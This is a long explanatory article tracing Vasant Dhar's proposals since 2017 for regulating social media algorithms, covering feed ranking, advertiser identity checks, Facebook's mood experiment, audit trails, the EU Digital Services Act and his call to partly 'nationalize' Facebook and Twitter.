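# Vasant Dhar on regulating social media algorithms and the harms of platforms

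## Before 2017: Dhar's rule for trusting algorithms, and how social media feeds work

Vasant Dhar is a professor at New York University, in the Stern School of Business and the Center for Data Science. He studies artificial intelligence (AI), particularly software that makes predictions from data. Since 2017 he has argued in op-eds, interviews and podcasts that the algorithms of Facebook, Twitter and similar platforms harm society and that governments should regulate them. Over the years he has proposed identity checks borrowed from banking, moral rules written into software, stored records that outsiders can inspect, partial nationalisation, and legal liability for harm.

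Dhar built algorithms for a living before he turned to the subject. In a Wall Street Journal podcast, he told Gerry Baker, the paper's editor at large, that medical diagnosis drew him into AI in 1979. Researchers were then writing expert systems, programs that apply rules collected from human specialists. He joined NYU Stern in 1983 and received his doctorate in AI in 1984, according to his faculty profile, *Vasant Dhar*. In the 1990s he moved to machine learning, in which software works out its own rules from data. According to Sincere, in *My Interview with AI Expert, Author, and Professor Vasant Dhar*, he had seen the method predict consumers' buying patterns at the market-research firm ACNielsen before he took it to a trading group at Morgan Stanley in 1994. He later built models at Deutsche Bank, and in 1998 he set up SCT Capital, a hedge fund whose algorithms still trade every day.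 He also served as editor-in-chief of *Big Data*, an academic journal.

### When to trust a machine with a decision

Dhar wanted to know why he had trusted an algorithm with his money long before he would have trusted one with his health. He published an answer, *When to Trust Robots with Decisions, and When Not To*, in the Harvard Business Review in May 2016. In the passage that NYU Stern (2016) reprinted, he proposes a framework for dividing decisions between people and machines, drawn from 25 years of building prediction systems for finance, healthcare, education and sports. The framework sorts problems by predictability, meaning how often a machine can get the answer right, and, independently, by how much damage a wrong decision does.

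He later turned the two dimensions into a chart, the "trust heatmap", which appears in his 2025 book *Thinking with Machines*. According to the newsletter Acronym, one axis runs from pure chance to complete certainty, and the other from errors with no consequences to errors with serious ones. On this account, trusting an algorithm means judging that its errors are either rare enough for their consequences to be tolerable or minor enough to tolerate even when there are many.

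Trading algorithms can work despite frequent errors because each loss is small and the edge multiplies over many trades. Dhar told Baker that nobody is likely to predict financial markets with better than 52 or 53% accuracy, because the data contain so much noise and so little signal. His own algorithms are right 50 to 54% of the time. He compares trading to tennis, where by his account Boris Becker won only 52% of his points but almost 80% of his matches.

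Suppose a trader makes independent bets of equal size, each with a 52% chance of winning, and pays no fees. The chance of being ahead is only about 62% after 100 bets but above 99.9% after 10,000, even though the predictions are no more accurate.

Dhar puts accuracy in healthcare at perhaps 75 or 80%, far higher than a trader could hope for, but he trusts algorithms less in medicine than in trading because he will not accept a missed cancer. He says people hesitate even over driverless cars, because an error can be fatal, although he puts the cars' accuracy at 99.999999% because their task is so well defined (that is a tree, that is a lane).

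That last figure, given in conversation, means one mistake in 100 million judgments if taken literally. A car judges its surroundings continuously, so at an assumed ten judgments a second it would make 100 million in about 116 days of non-stop driving. A large fleet would make that many in minutes. An error rate per judgment is therefore of little use without knowing how many judgments the machine makes. Dhar's map has no separate axis for volume, although his success as a trader depended on it.

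Another gap is that the two axes describe the machine and the stakes but not the person who would otherwise decide. A diagnostic program that errs in one case out of five would be alarming if doctors never erred, but if they erred in two out of five, refusing to use it would also lead to deaths. Dhar does consider this comparison. When Baker asked whether machines would come to outperform most fund managers and most doctors, Dhar called that largely true, and he expects patients to put growing trust in machines, or at least in physicians who use them. His view comes partly from his own experience as a patient. Two experienced urologists could not explain his high readings on a prostate test, and he blames the profession for not recording outcomes systematically. With proper records, he argues, a doctor could tell him what happened to thousands of patients with the same history. A problem's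 position on the map can therefore shift as data accumulate.

### How a platform ranks a feed

A recommendation algorithm is software that chooses and orders what each user of a platform sees. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Fixing the Feeds* (2025), a policy commentary by Alissa Cooper and Zander Arnao, describes how these algorithms usually work. The software collects data on the user's past behaviour and uses it to predict how likely the user is to engage with each available item, for instance by clicking, liking or sharing. It combines the predictions for each item into one score, sorts the items by score, and then adjusts the order for other considerations, such as variety.

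In an invented example, a platform is choosing which of three posts to put at the top of one user's feed. It counts a like as 1 point, a comment as 5 and a share as 10, and multiplies each by its predicted probability.

| Invented post | Chance of a like | Chance of a comment | Chance of a share | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A friend's graduation photo | 30% | 4% | 1% | 0.60 |
| A newspaper report on the school budget | 8% | 2% | 2% | 0.38 |
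| A stranger's angry accusation against a school board member | 10% | 12% | 6% | 1.30 |

The feed shows the accusation first, the photo second and the newspaper report last. If the user has just scrolled past two other posts by the stranger who posted the accusation, a variety rule might cut the accusation's score by 60%, to 0.52, and the photo would move into first place.

Two features of the calculation matter for the argument over regulation. First, predicted engagement does not account for whether the accusation is true, though a platform could add a term for that. Second, the order depends as much on the points the company chose as on the predictions. If the company had counted a like, a comment and a share as 1 point each, the scores would have been 0.35 for the photo, 0.12 for the report and 0.28 for the accusation. The photo would then have ranked first without any variety rule, even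 though the user's habits were the same.

Companies favour engagement because most of them depend on advertising, and a user who keeps scrolling sees more advertisements. The Knight-Georgetown Institute argues that a click is poor evidence of what a person wants, because people comment out of anger, or scroll on impulse and regret it afterwards. Cooper and Arnao would keep personalised ranking but base it on what users say they value on reflection, rather than switch to chronological feeds, as some lawmakers would require. Chronological feeds reward whoever posts most often, and research cited by Cooper and Arnao suggests that such feeds may also expose users to more abuse and untrustworthy material.

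### How ad targeting differs

Ad targeting is the use of software and data about users to choose who sees a paid message. In *The Economic Case for Regulating Social Media*, the economist Robert Frank (2021) says platforms make their money this way, using detailed behavioural information to direct ads to individual users. In the invented example, a candidate for the school board might pay to reach parents in one district who have recently commented on posts about schools. The stranger's accusation, by contrast, reached the top of the feed without payment because the software predicted a reaction to it.

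Ad targeting and feed ranking overlap in practice. Platforms use the same behavioural data for both, and they may also use predicted engagement to pick which of several ads a user sees next. The difference still matters for remedies. Verifying every ad buyer's identity would do nothing about an unpaid post that spreads because people are furious about it, and changing the ranking weights would not stop a foreign government from buying ads under a false name.

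### Where a feed belongs on the map

In his TEDx talk *When Should We Trust Machines?*, Dhar (2018) discussed investing, sports, driverless cars and social media platforms, asking how often the machine errs in each case and how serious its errors are. The University of Delaware's abstract for a seminar he gave that September, *When Should We Trust Artificial Intelligence?* (2018), adds that policymakers could use the heatmap to evaluate the risks of different policies on data use.

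A social media feed looks like trading if each recommendation is judged separately, because its predictions are often wrong but the errors hardly matter. An article on Robohub makes this point about Amazon and Netflix, whose customers ignore irrelevant suggestions. By that standard, people can safely let a machine decide what a feed shows.

The harm looks larger when all the recommendations are counted together and people who are not on the platform are included. Economists call a cost an externality when a business imposes it on people outside the transaction and does not pay for it. Smoke from a factory is the textbook case. The school board member in the example may not have an account, but if thousands of her neighbours see a false accusation and some of them threaten her, she is harmed and neither the platform nor its users pay for it. To use invented figures again, suppose a platform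 ranks 100 billion items a day and one in a million does ten dollars' worth of damage to an outsider. The average damage per item is a thousandth of a cent, too little for anyone to notice, but the total is a million dollars a day.

This step from one minor error to billions of them goes beyond Dhar's rule. Large numbers alone don't justify it, because benefits multiply too. A feed that gives a billion people a little pleasure or a useful piece of news may do more good than harm. Small errors may also cancel out. Dhar can tolerate his trading losses because he spreads his bets, so gains on some offset losses on others. A feed offers less of that protection if one set of weights ranks posts for a whole population, because a tilt towards angry material then reaches everyone at once. Dhar described a similar danger in finance when he told Sincere that if all investors came to trust the same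 AI and act on the same signal, they would herd, and shocks would be bigger when something went wrong. Only evidence can show whether feeds actually do damage in this way.

An error is also harder to define for a feed than for a trade, which either makes or loses money. If the software predicts that a user will comment on the accusation and she does, the prediction was right by the platform's measure. But she may wish she had never seen the post, and the board member certainly wishes the user hadn't. A feed could therefore score high on predictability while doing the harm that the other axis is meant to capture, and better predictions would not reduce that harm.

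Dhar was looking at this wider kind of harm before he wrote about regulating it. In November 2016, the month of the US presidential election, he invited Phil Howard and Gillian Bolsover to edit a special issue of *Big Data* on computational propaganda, the use of automated tools to manipulate public opinion. In his introduction, *Should We Regulate Digital Platforms?*, Dhar linked the subject to the question of how far social media had been used to manipulate that election.

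### What US law allows

Two pieces of American law affect any answer to the question in that title. One is Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996. Congress passed it after a New York court ruled in 1995 that the online service Prodigy could be liable for a user's defamatory post, partly because Prodigy moderated its message boards. Under that ruling, a service that removed some bad material ran a greater legal risk than one that removed none.

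Section 230 reversed this. Courts may not treat an online service as the publisher or speaker of information that somebody else provided. The school board member can therefore sue the stranger for defamation, but generally not the platform that carried his post. The same usually holds for a false claim in a paid ad. A separate clause protects services that remove material in good faith because they find it objectionable. Section 230 does not protect a company from liability for content it writes or helps to create, from federal criminal law, or from intellectual property claims. The statute does not mention recommendation algorithms, and lawyers disagree about whether pushing a post to the top of a feed is publishing another person's words or an act of the company's own. The Supreme Court took up that question in *Gonzalez v. Google* but decided the case in 2023 without answering it.

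The First Amendment forbids Congress to abridge the freedom of speech, and courts apply the same ban to the states and other public authorities. It does not bind private companies, so a user whose post Facebook deletes may feel censored but has no First Amendment claim against Facebook. If a law ordered Facebook to delete the post, the user might well have a claim against the government.

Companies also have speech rights. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court's majority reasoned that a platform is expressing itself when it selects and arranges other people's posts according to its own standards, much as a newspaper editor does. The majority left open whether this is also true of a feed that responds only to how users behave, which is close to how pure engagement ranking works. This uncertainty affects even modest rules. In the Lawfare version of their commentary, Cooper and Arnao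 (2025) ask for little more than disclosure, user choice, safer defaults for minors and long-term testing, and they concede that courts might still strike down a law based on their guidelines.

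## 2017 and 2018: bank-style identity checks and moral rules in software

Dhar's editorial *Should We Regulate Digital Platforms?* came out on 14 December 2017, in the issue of *Big Data* on computational propaganda that he had commissioned a year earlier. He supported regulation, though he admitted there were no easy answers. He thought the 2016 election had shown for the first time how vulnerable social media were to mass political manipulation, and he feared that rogue governments or groups could use the platforms as weapons at very little cost.

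Dhar objected in particular to "algorithmic neutrality", his name for the platforms' position that their software takes no side on the content it spreads. Sheryl Sandberg, then Facebook's chief operating officer, made a similar argument in 2017, in remarks quoted by the Shorenstein Center. She said Facebook was a technology company that hired engineers, not reporters, and did not cover the news. She also accepted that Facebook's responsibility grew with its size. Dhar found neutrality hard to reconcile with a 2012 study in which, as he put it, Facebook showed that it could manipulate users' moods through the messages it fed them.

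### The 2012 mood experiment

Adam Kramer of Facebook designed the study with Guillory and Hancock of Cornell University, and they published it in 2014 as *Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks*. For one week in January 2012, they altered the feeds of 689,003 people who used Facebook in English. For one group, the software withheld some of their friends' posts that contained a positive word, and for another, some that contained a negative word. Each such post had a 10% to 90% chance of being withheld each time the user loaded the feed.

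Each group had its own control group, which lost the same share of posts at random. The controls had to be separate because 46.8% of posts contained a positive word and only 22.4% contained a negative one, so withholding a tenth of the positive posts shortened a feed more than twice as much as withholding a tenth of the negative posts. The researchers then used a program to count the emotional words in the users' own posts.

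| Posts withheld | Change in users' positive words | Change in users' negative words |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | down 0.1 percentage points (d = 0.02) | up 0.04 points (d = 0.001) |
| Negative | up 0.06 points (d = 0.008) | down 0.07 points (d = 0.02) |

The figure d is the difference between a group and its control divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individuals vary. The smallest value is probably a misprint, since the paper's test statistic implies about 0.01, but all four effects are tiny. The largest amounts to one fewer emotional word per thousand, as Kramer put it in a comment that the Pew Research Center reports. Tal Yarkoni, a psychologist quoted in *Actually, it hardly proves anything*, compared it to making American men about a twentieth of an inch taller on average. If someone picked one user at random from the group shown fewer positive posts and one from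 its control, the first would be the less positive writer about 50.6% of the time.

Kramer and his co-authors had already argued that small effects add up on a network of Facebook's size, to hundreds of thousands of emotional expressions a day by early 2013. Dhar's trading profits also come from many small gains. But those gains all go into one account, whereas a slightly gloomier choice of words spread across a huge population may never harm anyone in it.

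It is also doubtful that the study measured mood. John Grohol, a psychologist whom BuzzFeed News interviewed, pointed out that the researchers never gave users a mood questionnaire and that the word-counting program handles short texts badly. A post reading "not happy today" would count as positive under the study's definition. The literature review in the 2025 paper *Digital emotional regulation paradox* reports that later work replicated the effect on other platforms, so the finding may well be real. However, it concerns emotional language, not votes or political beliefs.

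The experiment therefore supports Dhar's argument that platforms are not neutral much better than his argument that outsiders can use them to influence people. Changing what the feed showed did change what people wrote, though only slightly. The amount they wrote changed more than the tone. Users shown fewer positive posts wrote 3.3% fewer words, which gives a company that depends on engagement a commercial reason to care how emotional its feed is. But the experiment does not show that outsiders can have the same effect, because Facebook controlled the ranking and could hide friends' posts from users, which a foreign government cannot do by buying ads.

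Nobody outside Facebook had to approve the experiment's data collection. In July 2014 the journal's editor-in-chief, Verma, published *Editorial Expression of Concern and Correction*, which explained that Cornell's ethics board had considered the work outside its remit because Facebook ran it for internal purposes. As a private company, Facebook also did not have to follow the federal rules on research with human subjects. Verma worried that users had not properly consented and had no chance to opt out. Concerns about oversight and consent may support the case for regulation better than the experiment's result does.

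### What "know your customer" would require

Dhar's first concrete remedy, bank-style identity checks, dealt with the outsiders. Banks are legally required to verify who their customers are, a duty called know your customer (KYC). The April 2019 Gulf News column *What social media giants can learn from banks* describes the process. A new customer gives a name, address, date of birth and Social Security number, and the bank compares them with databases to confirm that the person exists. It also looks for a criminal record that might point to money laundering and checks whether the customer is on a list of people whose public positions expose them to bribery.

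Tom Glocer, a former chief executive of Thomson Reuters and a Facebook shareholder, had proposed the same KYC duty for social media in November 2017, a month before Dhar. Glocer traces the duty in American banking to the Bank Secrecy Act of 1970. He recalls that banks complained about the cost and some never adapted, but says drug lords and dictators now find it harder to use the banking system. He would impose KYC on every platform with more than 100,000 users. Even the Russian security service could still buy ads if the platform prominently disclosed the true source of the money rather than accepting a front group's name.

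Dhar's own statements are less specific. He told Vox on 19 March 2018 that platforms "should know who's paying them", a remark reprinted in NYU Stern's *Professor Vasant Dhar explains why social media platforms need to vet* (2018). As he describes it, the duty covers advertisers but not ordinary users. A platform would have to establish an advertiser's legal identity before running the first ad. For the check to be of much use, the platform would also have to find out who is behind a company or committee. Dhar does not say whether the public would learn this too, which matters because voters gain little if only Facebook knows the name.

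Ads were also the smaller part of the Russian campaign. Facebook told Congress in 2017 that ads from the Internet Research Agency, the Russian company behind much of the campaign, had reached about 11 million Americans, while the agency's unpaid posts may have reached 126 million.

### Cambridge Analytica

The Vox interview took place days after newspapers revealed how Cambridge Analytica, a political consulting firm, had obtained data on Facebook users. According to MSUToday (2018), the academic Aleksandr Kogan used online surveys to collect personal information about tens of millions of Americans, including friends of the people who answered. He passed it to the firm, which aimed to identify potential Trump voters and shape the campaign's messages. Kogan said that his research was legal and that its political use had stunned him. Democracy Now! reported that by the time Mark Zuckerberg,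 Facebook's chief executive, testified to Congress in April, the number of users known to be affected exceeded 87 million.

The only published reply that names Dhar had appeared in March, within days of the first reports. Techdirt's *How 'Regulating Facebook' Could Make Everyone's Concerns Worse, Not Better* objected that KYC had nothing to do with the scandal, because Facebook knew who its customer was and knew that an academic was collecting data. It argued that KYC would not have stopped the Russian ads either, since the buyers worked hard to pass as Americans. It also argued that the rule would entrench Facebook, the company it was meant to restrain, because Facebook could easily pay for the checks while smaller rivals would find them ruinous. Techdirt preferred to give users more control over their data, with outside tools to manage it.

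This is right about Cambridge Analytica. Whether it is right about the Russian ads depends on how thorough the check is, but the precedent is discouraging. US prosecutors alleged in February 2018 that the Internet Research Agency had used stolen American identities to open PayPal accounts, even though financial rules already required PayPal to verify its customers. Glocer's threshold would exempt only very small platforms, so the requirement would also cover a site with 100,001 users, which is very different from Facebook.

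Dhar was no longer satisfied with KYC, and on 26 March he told Yahoo Finance that it would be a good start but "really doesn't go far enough", according to NYU Stern's *Professor Vasant Dhar discusses how the regulation of financial services* (2018). He still used finance as his model for thinking about platforms. Two weeks later he told the Canadian channel BNN that the details needed working out but that doing nothing was no longer an option, according to NYU Stern's *In an in-depth interview, Professor Vasant Dhar explains* (2018).

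The comparison with finance works best where a platform takes money from a stranger, as a bank does. It works less well for a platform's other activities, because turning away an unidentified user may deny him an audience as well as an account.

### Anonymous speech

The Gulf News column went further than Dhar and proposed checking every user. Facebook, which reported 2.3 billion users, had closed more than 1.5 billion fake accounts between April and September 2018. The column pointed to Nextdoor, a neighbourhood network that verifies a newcomer's address through a credit card or phone number, or by mailing a card with a code. But it conceded that many people in poorer countries have neither a credit card nor a fixed address, and that Facebook was a questionable choice to hold more personal data because it had recently admitted to storing tens of millions of passwords insecurely.

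Universal checks would also burden people who have good reasons to hide their names, such as an employee exposing her employer or a teenager asking about his sexuality. The U.S. Supreme Court protected anonymous speech in *McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Commission* (1995), siding with a woman whom Ohio had fined for handing out unsigned leaflets against a school tax. A platform could reduce the burden by keeping names private, but hackers could still steal the records and courts could order their release.

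*Governments Should Mandate Tiered Anonymity on Social-Media Platforms* (2025) tries to limit the damage by making the requirements stricter for accounts with more reach. Small accounts could stay pseudonymous, accounts with some influence would have to link privately to a legal identity, and the largest accounts' posts would go through independent fact-checking. This would protect the teenager but perhaps not the employee, whose disclosure matters most if it spreads. Compulsory fact-checking would be unlikely to survive in an American court.

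Britain has chosen to make identity verification voluntary. Its Online Safety Act provides for the largest platforms to offer it to adults, along with a way to filter out unverified accounts. By September 2026 Facebook had a free "Verified" badge. In *Meta's new "Facebook Verified" badge*, written for the campaign group Clean Up the Internet, Babbs and Stewardson (2026) take the badge as proof that users want verification and that platforms can afford to offer it for free. They also think the badge falls short and want the regulator, Ofcom, to set standards.

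Dhar's narrower version, for people who pay, is easier to defend. In *Fool Me Once*, Wood and Ravel (2018) argue that government must not regulate the content of political speech but can and should require transparency about online political advertising. The Supreme Court upheld disclosure rules for election ads in *Citizens United* (2010), while striking down limits on corporate spending. But in 2019 a federal appeals court stopped Maryland from requiring the newspapers that had sued it to publish details of the political ads on their websites.

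### Ad rules by 2026

In 2018, Congress was already debating the Honest Ads Act, which would have required disclosure for online political ads and obliged platforms to make reasonable efforts to keep foreign buyers out. *Regulating the Most Accessible Marketplace of Ideas in History*, a note in the *California Law Review*, urged Congress to pass it. The bill stalled, but Facebook, Google and Twitter tightened their own policies under the threat of regulation, and in 2022 the Federal Election Commission extended "paid for by" notices to paid political ads online.

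The European Union went further. Since October 2025, its rules have required political ads to carry a label showing who paid for them, and have barred sponsors from outside the EU in the three months before a vote. Google and Meta, Facebook's parent company, responded by ending political ad sales in the EU, so honest campaigners can no longer buy ads from them any more than dishonest ones can.

Verification of advertisers in general remains patchy. For *Advertiser Verification Across Platforms* (2026), staff of the campaign group Check My Ads Institute signed up as advertisers and found no common standard. Only TikTok, Google and Microsoft asked for proof of identity. Google was the strictest, and selected the group for a second round of checks more than six months after the group's first campaign. X, formerly Twitter, marked the account as "verified" within one second of the group buying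 a $10 monthly subscription. The group wants a know-your-customer (KYC) law requiring platforms to identify an advertiser's real owners before selling it anything.

The best evidence that such a law would work comes from Meta. In late 2025 Reuters obtained internal company documents on universal advertiser verification, an identity check that every advertiser must pass before the platform accepts its ads (Carrier Management, 2025). Meta's analysts expected the check to reduce scam ads significantly, and Google has already verified more than 90% of its advertisers (Communicate Online, *Meta Devised 'Playbook' to Delay Action Against Scam Ads, Reuters Report Reveals*). Meta's analysts also expected it to cost about $2 billion to introduce and to reduce revenue by up to 4.8% (SiliconANGLE, 2026), which is up to $7.9 billion a year on revenue of $164.5 billion.

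Meta therefore chose to verify advertisers only where the law required it, as in Taiwan and Singapore. When it feared that Japan would also require verification, it launched an enforcement blitz and worked to make scam ads "not findable", a phrase from documents described in Interaksyon's *Meta created 'playbook' to fend off pressure to crack down on scammers* (2026). Japan did not impose the requirement. This is a clear externality because the victims bear the loss, while the company that could prevent much of it earns money from the ads.

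Governments pressed platforms harder in 2026. Meta began verifying ads in Poland after a request for a €250 million fine (iMagazine, *Wniosek o miliardową karę i nagły zwrot*, 2026). In September the US Federal Trade Commission took a first step towards a rule that could require ad platforms to combat fake ads (MediaPost, *FTC Considers Requiring Online Ad Platforms Combat Fake Ads*, 2026). On 3 December the EU told Meta to overhaul its handling of scam ads or risk a heavy fine (ABC News, *EU regulator calls on Meta to overhaul how it handles scam ads*, 2026). The EU's preliminary findings call for better verification of advertisers (Abdullahi, *EU Says Meta Failed to Curb Scam Ads on Facebook and Instagram*, 2026).

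Dhar's idea has thus gained more acceptance as a way to fight fraud, a use that Quartz linked to him in 2019, than as a way to fight the election interference that prompted it. Open Rights Group (2025), a British digital rights organisation, still lists election manipulation among the ways bad actors exploit Meta's ad targeting.

### "Morals as code"

By late 2018 Dhar's focus had moved from ad buyers to content. In October a gunman killed 11 people at a Pittsburgh synagogue after posting antisemitic messages on Gab, a lightly moderated network, and many people concluded that Gab should not exist. Dhar (2018), in *What Lawmakers Need to Do to Police Online Content*, an op-ed for The Hill, asked where to draw the line and whether machines could help. Facebook then employed roughly 20,000 people to police its content. He called this commendable but not a long-term solution, and argued that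 the answer must be algorithmic, with "morals as code".

Facebook had 2.3 billion users and one moderator for every 115,000 of them, which supports Dhar's case for putting moral rules in software. To derive those rules from data, a company would probably collect many posts, have people mark each as acceptable or not, and train software to predict the mark for a new post. The software would then remove any post whose predicted chance of being unacceptable was above a threshold set by the company.

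The difficulty is errors, as Dhar's rule for trusting machines would suggest. Suppose, with invented figures, that users publish a billion posts a day and one in a thousand breaks the rule. Software that catches 95% of the bad posts and wrongly flags only 1% of the good ones would flag 950,000 bad posts and almost 10 million good ones. If it removed every post it flagged, about nine in ten removals would be mistakes. If it passed the flagged posts to 20,000 moderators instead, each would have about 547 to judge a day, or about 53 seconds per post in an eight-hour shift. That work would be grim but possible, which suggests that software would change the moderators' job more than eliminate it.

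Research on hate speech supports the same conclusion. *Uncovering coded antisemitism online takes both human expertise and AI automation* (Religion News Service, 2026) describes software that looks for words that are unusually frequent in a post but rare on the platform, then examines the context for antisemitic meaning. The software has to keep learning because the vocabulary changes, and a rule trained on last year's posts would miss new code words. One term, "DOTR", means nothing to most readers but abbreviates "Day of the Rope", a phrase from a 1978 book by a neo-Nazi.

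Data also don't settle whose morals the software should learn. *Encoded Laws, Policies, and Virtues*, an article in the *Cornell Policy Review*, warns that engineers who optimise a system may write policies and values into it without noticing, and that real-world data contain biases. This supports Dhar's case against the platforms, whose ranking formulas already contain such choices. It also means he needs someone to decide what is acceptable when the people labelling the posts disagree.

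Dhar called morals as code the cleanest way to think about regulating platforms without violating the First Amendment. Perhaps he meant that a rule fixed in advance treats all speakers alike, while an official judging posts one by one can favour his friends. Consistency is an advantage, but it does not answer the constitutional objection, which depends on who made the rule. A moral code that Facebook writes for itself is not regulation, and if Congress dictates the code, the government is restricting speech whether a clerk or a program enforces it. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, holds that government may regulate speech directly tied to violence, such as terrorism, but that broader efforts are probably unconstitutional.

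Dhar had recognised part of the problem that May, when Facebook and Twitter tightened their rules on political ads. He told Barron's that removing bad actors without curtailing free speech was "a fine line", as quoted in NYU Stern's *Professor Vasant Dhar comments on Facebook's regulations around political advertising* (2018). A more modest law could let each company choose its own moral code and require only that the company publish it and apply it as written. To enforce that law, a regulator would need a record of what the software had removed and why. Dhar took up such records, or audit trails, in 2020.

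## 2020 and 2021: audit trails and partial nationalisation

By the autumn of 2020, Dhar thought the platforms threatened liberal democracy more than Donald Trump did. In September, he and the historian Helena Rosenblatt argued in *Social Media Platforms Are Undermining Our Democracy* (Dhar, 2020) that the algorithms companies use for targeted marketing also work for mass manipulation. On 15 November, two days before the heads of Facebook and Twitter were due to testify in Congress, he published *3 Ways to Increase Social Media Platforms' Transparency* in The Hill.

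He wrote that banks misbehaved for decades while no one was looking, and that transparency then fixed the major problems. He wanted lawmakers to make platforms as open as the US financial system, which he called the most trusted in the world. He said outsiders could not tell what the recommendation and targeting algorithms do all day, or why. They also could not tell whether the companies keep an audit trail of their interventions against users, advertisers or content, or whether an investigator could go back to political posts from a few years earlier to find out if somebody had committed a crime.

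He opened the op-ed by calling the rise of social media "correlated with" political polarisation in the United States. In the next sentence he said the platforms had created division, which a correlation cannot establish. Polarisation was already growing before Facebook existed, and some of the clearest causal evidence came only in 2025, from an experiment with X feeds described in *Algorithms Shift Polarization* (Becker, 2025). The gap between correlation and causation weakens the case for heavier remedies more than the case for transparency, because one reason to keep records is to find out whether feeds polarise people.

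Brookings' *How online platform transparency can improve content moderation and algorithmic performance* traces the comparison with banks to the railroads, where American regulators began by demanding disclosure and ended with full public-utility regulation. But bank examiners had access to banks' books before the 2008 crisis and did not prevent it.

### One post, recorded

The invented school board example shows what an audit trail would have to contain. According to the Shorenstein Center, ranking systems use hundreds and sometimes thousands of signals, including the user's age, location and device and the habits of the user's friends. A record of the stranger's accusation appearing once in one user's feed might look like this.

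| Entry | Invented value | What an investigator could check |
|---|---|---|
| Appearance | User 48213, first place, 7:42 pm on 3 May | How many people saw the post, and how many live near the board member |
| Signals | Commented on 14 school posts this month | Whether the software used data that the law puts off limits |
| Predictions | Like 10%, comment 12%, share 6% | Whether such predictions usually come true |
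| Points | Like 1, comment 5, share 10 | Who chose these numbers, and when |
| Adjustments | None | Whether an employee or a special rule moved the post |
| Result | User commented after 40 seconds | What the company learned and did next |

An investigator could use these entries to rerun the ranking. The accusation would still have beaten the graduation photo by 0.82 to 0.44 if a comment had counted 1 point instead of 5, and by 0.76 to 0.51 if a share had counted 1 point instead of 10. The photo would have come first only if both had counted 1 point. The accusation therefore came first because of the company's general preference for active responses, not because of any single setting.

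The record could not show that the post led a neighbour to threaten the board member. To show that, an investigator would need a comparison group that did not see the post, like the control groups in Facebook's mood experiment.

Storage is a smaller obstacle than it looks. A platform that ranks 100 billion items a day and keeps 1,000 signals for each, at four bytes a signal, would add 400 terabytes of data a day. It could keep a random sample of one appearance in a thousand and still measure whether its feed favours angry posts. But if 5,000 neighbours saw the accusation, the sample would contain only about five of those appearances, too few to be much use to someone investigating a crime. Answering Dhar's question about crimes requires something close to the full record, which would also list everything each user has read.

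Other reformers have asked for less. The German Marshall Fund's *Immediate Bipartisan Fixes for Social Media* proposes a "black box data recorder" of how platforms enforce their own rules, so that auditors can see which policies a company applies, to whom and how often. Companies publish reports on this, but ADL's *Platform Transparency Reports* says outsiders cannot verify them.

Jim Harper, who testified in the Senate in 2022, opposed all compulsory disclosure. He argued that it would help people evade moderation, and that most businesses have a constitutional right not to be inspected without warning or reason. He compared a standing disclosure requirement to a general warrant. Banks are a weak precedent here because they accept examiners as a condition of their charters, which websites do not need.

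An auditor also needs a rule to audit against, and in 2020 no American law defined what a feed could not do. In *Elon Musk is right about Twitter and solving Section 230*, a column for The Hill on Musk's purchase of Twitter, Dhar says that financial firms must show on demand that they have obeyed rules such as the ban on market manipulation. He adds that regulators audit very few firms, but the threat of an audit deters the rest. How well the threat works depends on the penalty, which Dhar does not specify for platforms. If a company would gain $10 million from a violation and an audit has a 2% chance of catching it, the fine must exceed $500 million to make the violation unprofitable on average.

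In the same column, he praised Musk for proposing to publish Twitter's algorithm and to log every change to the rules in a public ledger. Unlike published code, which shows how a feed could rank posts, a stored record shows how it actually ranked them. Under Musk, Twitter became harder to study in at least one respect. Belli (2026) reports in *AI Chatbots Need the Guardrails Social Media Never Got* that in 2023 Twitter ended free data access for academics and began charging up to tens of thousands of dollars a month. Belli, who co-founded Twitter's team for machine-learning ethics, adds that in 2021 Facebook suspended the accounts of researchers at Dhar's own university while they were studying its political ads. American companies could restrict access in these ways because they had granted it voluntarily.

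### The Digital Services Act

The European Union has made such access a legal duty. Its Digital Services Act (DSA) became law in 2022 and has applied in full since February 2024. The strictest duties fall on platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. *Thwarting disinformation, defending democracy* (2022) described the draft as requiring these companies to assess the social and political risks of their systems, act to limit those risks, and open the assessments and related data to government bodies and researchers.

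The Act answers several of Dhar's questions. A platform must publish the main criteria by which it ranks posts and must tell users why it removed or demoted their post or suspended their account. It must also send those reasons to a public database. Independent auditors examine the largest platforms every year, at the platforms' expense, and the European Commission can demand access to data and algorithms.

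But the Act does not require a record of each recommendation. The stranger would be entitled to an explanation if Facebook took down the accusation, but the board member would not be entitled to one if Facebook put it at the top of 5,000 feeds. The compulsory ad archive also has to keep each ad for only a year after it last ran, so somebody investigating an election from "a few years ago" could still find nothing.

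Enforcement has focused on transparency. In October 2025 the Commission preliminarily found that Meta and TikTok made it too hard for researchers to get public data. That December it issued its first fine under the Act, charging X €120 million for a misleading verification badge, a poor ad archive and obstructing researchers. Fines can reach 6% of worldwide turnover, which would be almost $10 billion for Meta. The December 2026 findings on Meta's scam ads address harm more directly.

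Brookings' *Transparency is essential for effective social media regulation* notes that the Act consists almost entirely of transparency requirements, and says some experts consider transparency a "timid" remedy. By January 2021, Dhar too wanted more than transparency.

### The argument for "nationalizing"

On 6 January 2021 Trump supporters stormed the US Capitol. Facebook then blocked his account indefinitely and Twitter banned him for good. Dhar (2021) responded on 15 January with *'Nationalize' Facebook and Twitter as public goods*, again in The Hill.

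Dhar argues that if the companies can silence a president without warning, they can silence anyone. He says they have grown so large that they are now the public square, and he quotes Barack Obama's 2017 remark that they are a public good as well as a commercial enterprise. Yet they run the square for revenue, and Section 230 protects them while other people bear the harms, which he says include polarisation and the incitement of normal people to riot. In his view, lawmakers who let the ban stand would be conceding that chief executives decide what counts as free speech.

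He concludes from this that the public should set the rules, which it can do only through government. He wants the law to treat platforms above a certain size as public goods, apply the First Amendment to them and set rules of participation. He calls this partly "nationalizing" them, with the quotation marks his own, but he does not propose that the state buy shares or appoint managers. The owners would keep the business but lose the power to decide whom to admit and on what terms.

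He also says that he has long wanted platforms to know their "customers and users", but in 2018 he spoke only of those who pay. Including users would extend the proposal to the employee who exposes her employer anonymously.

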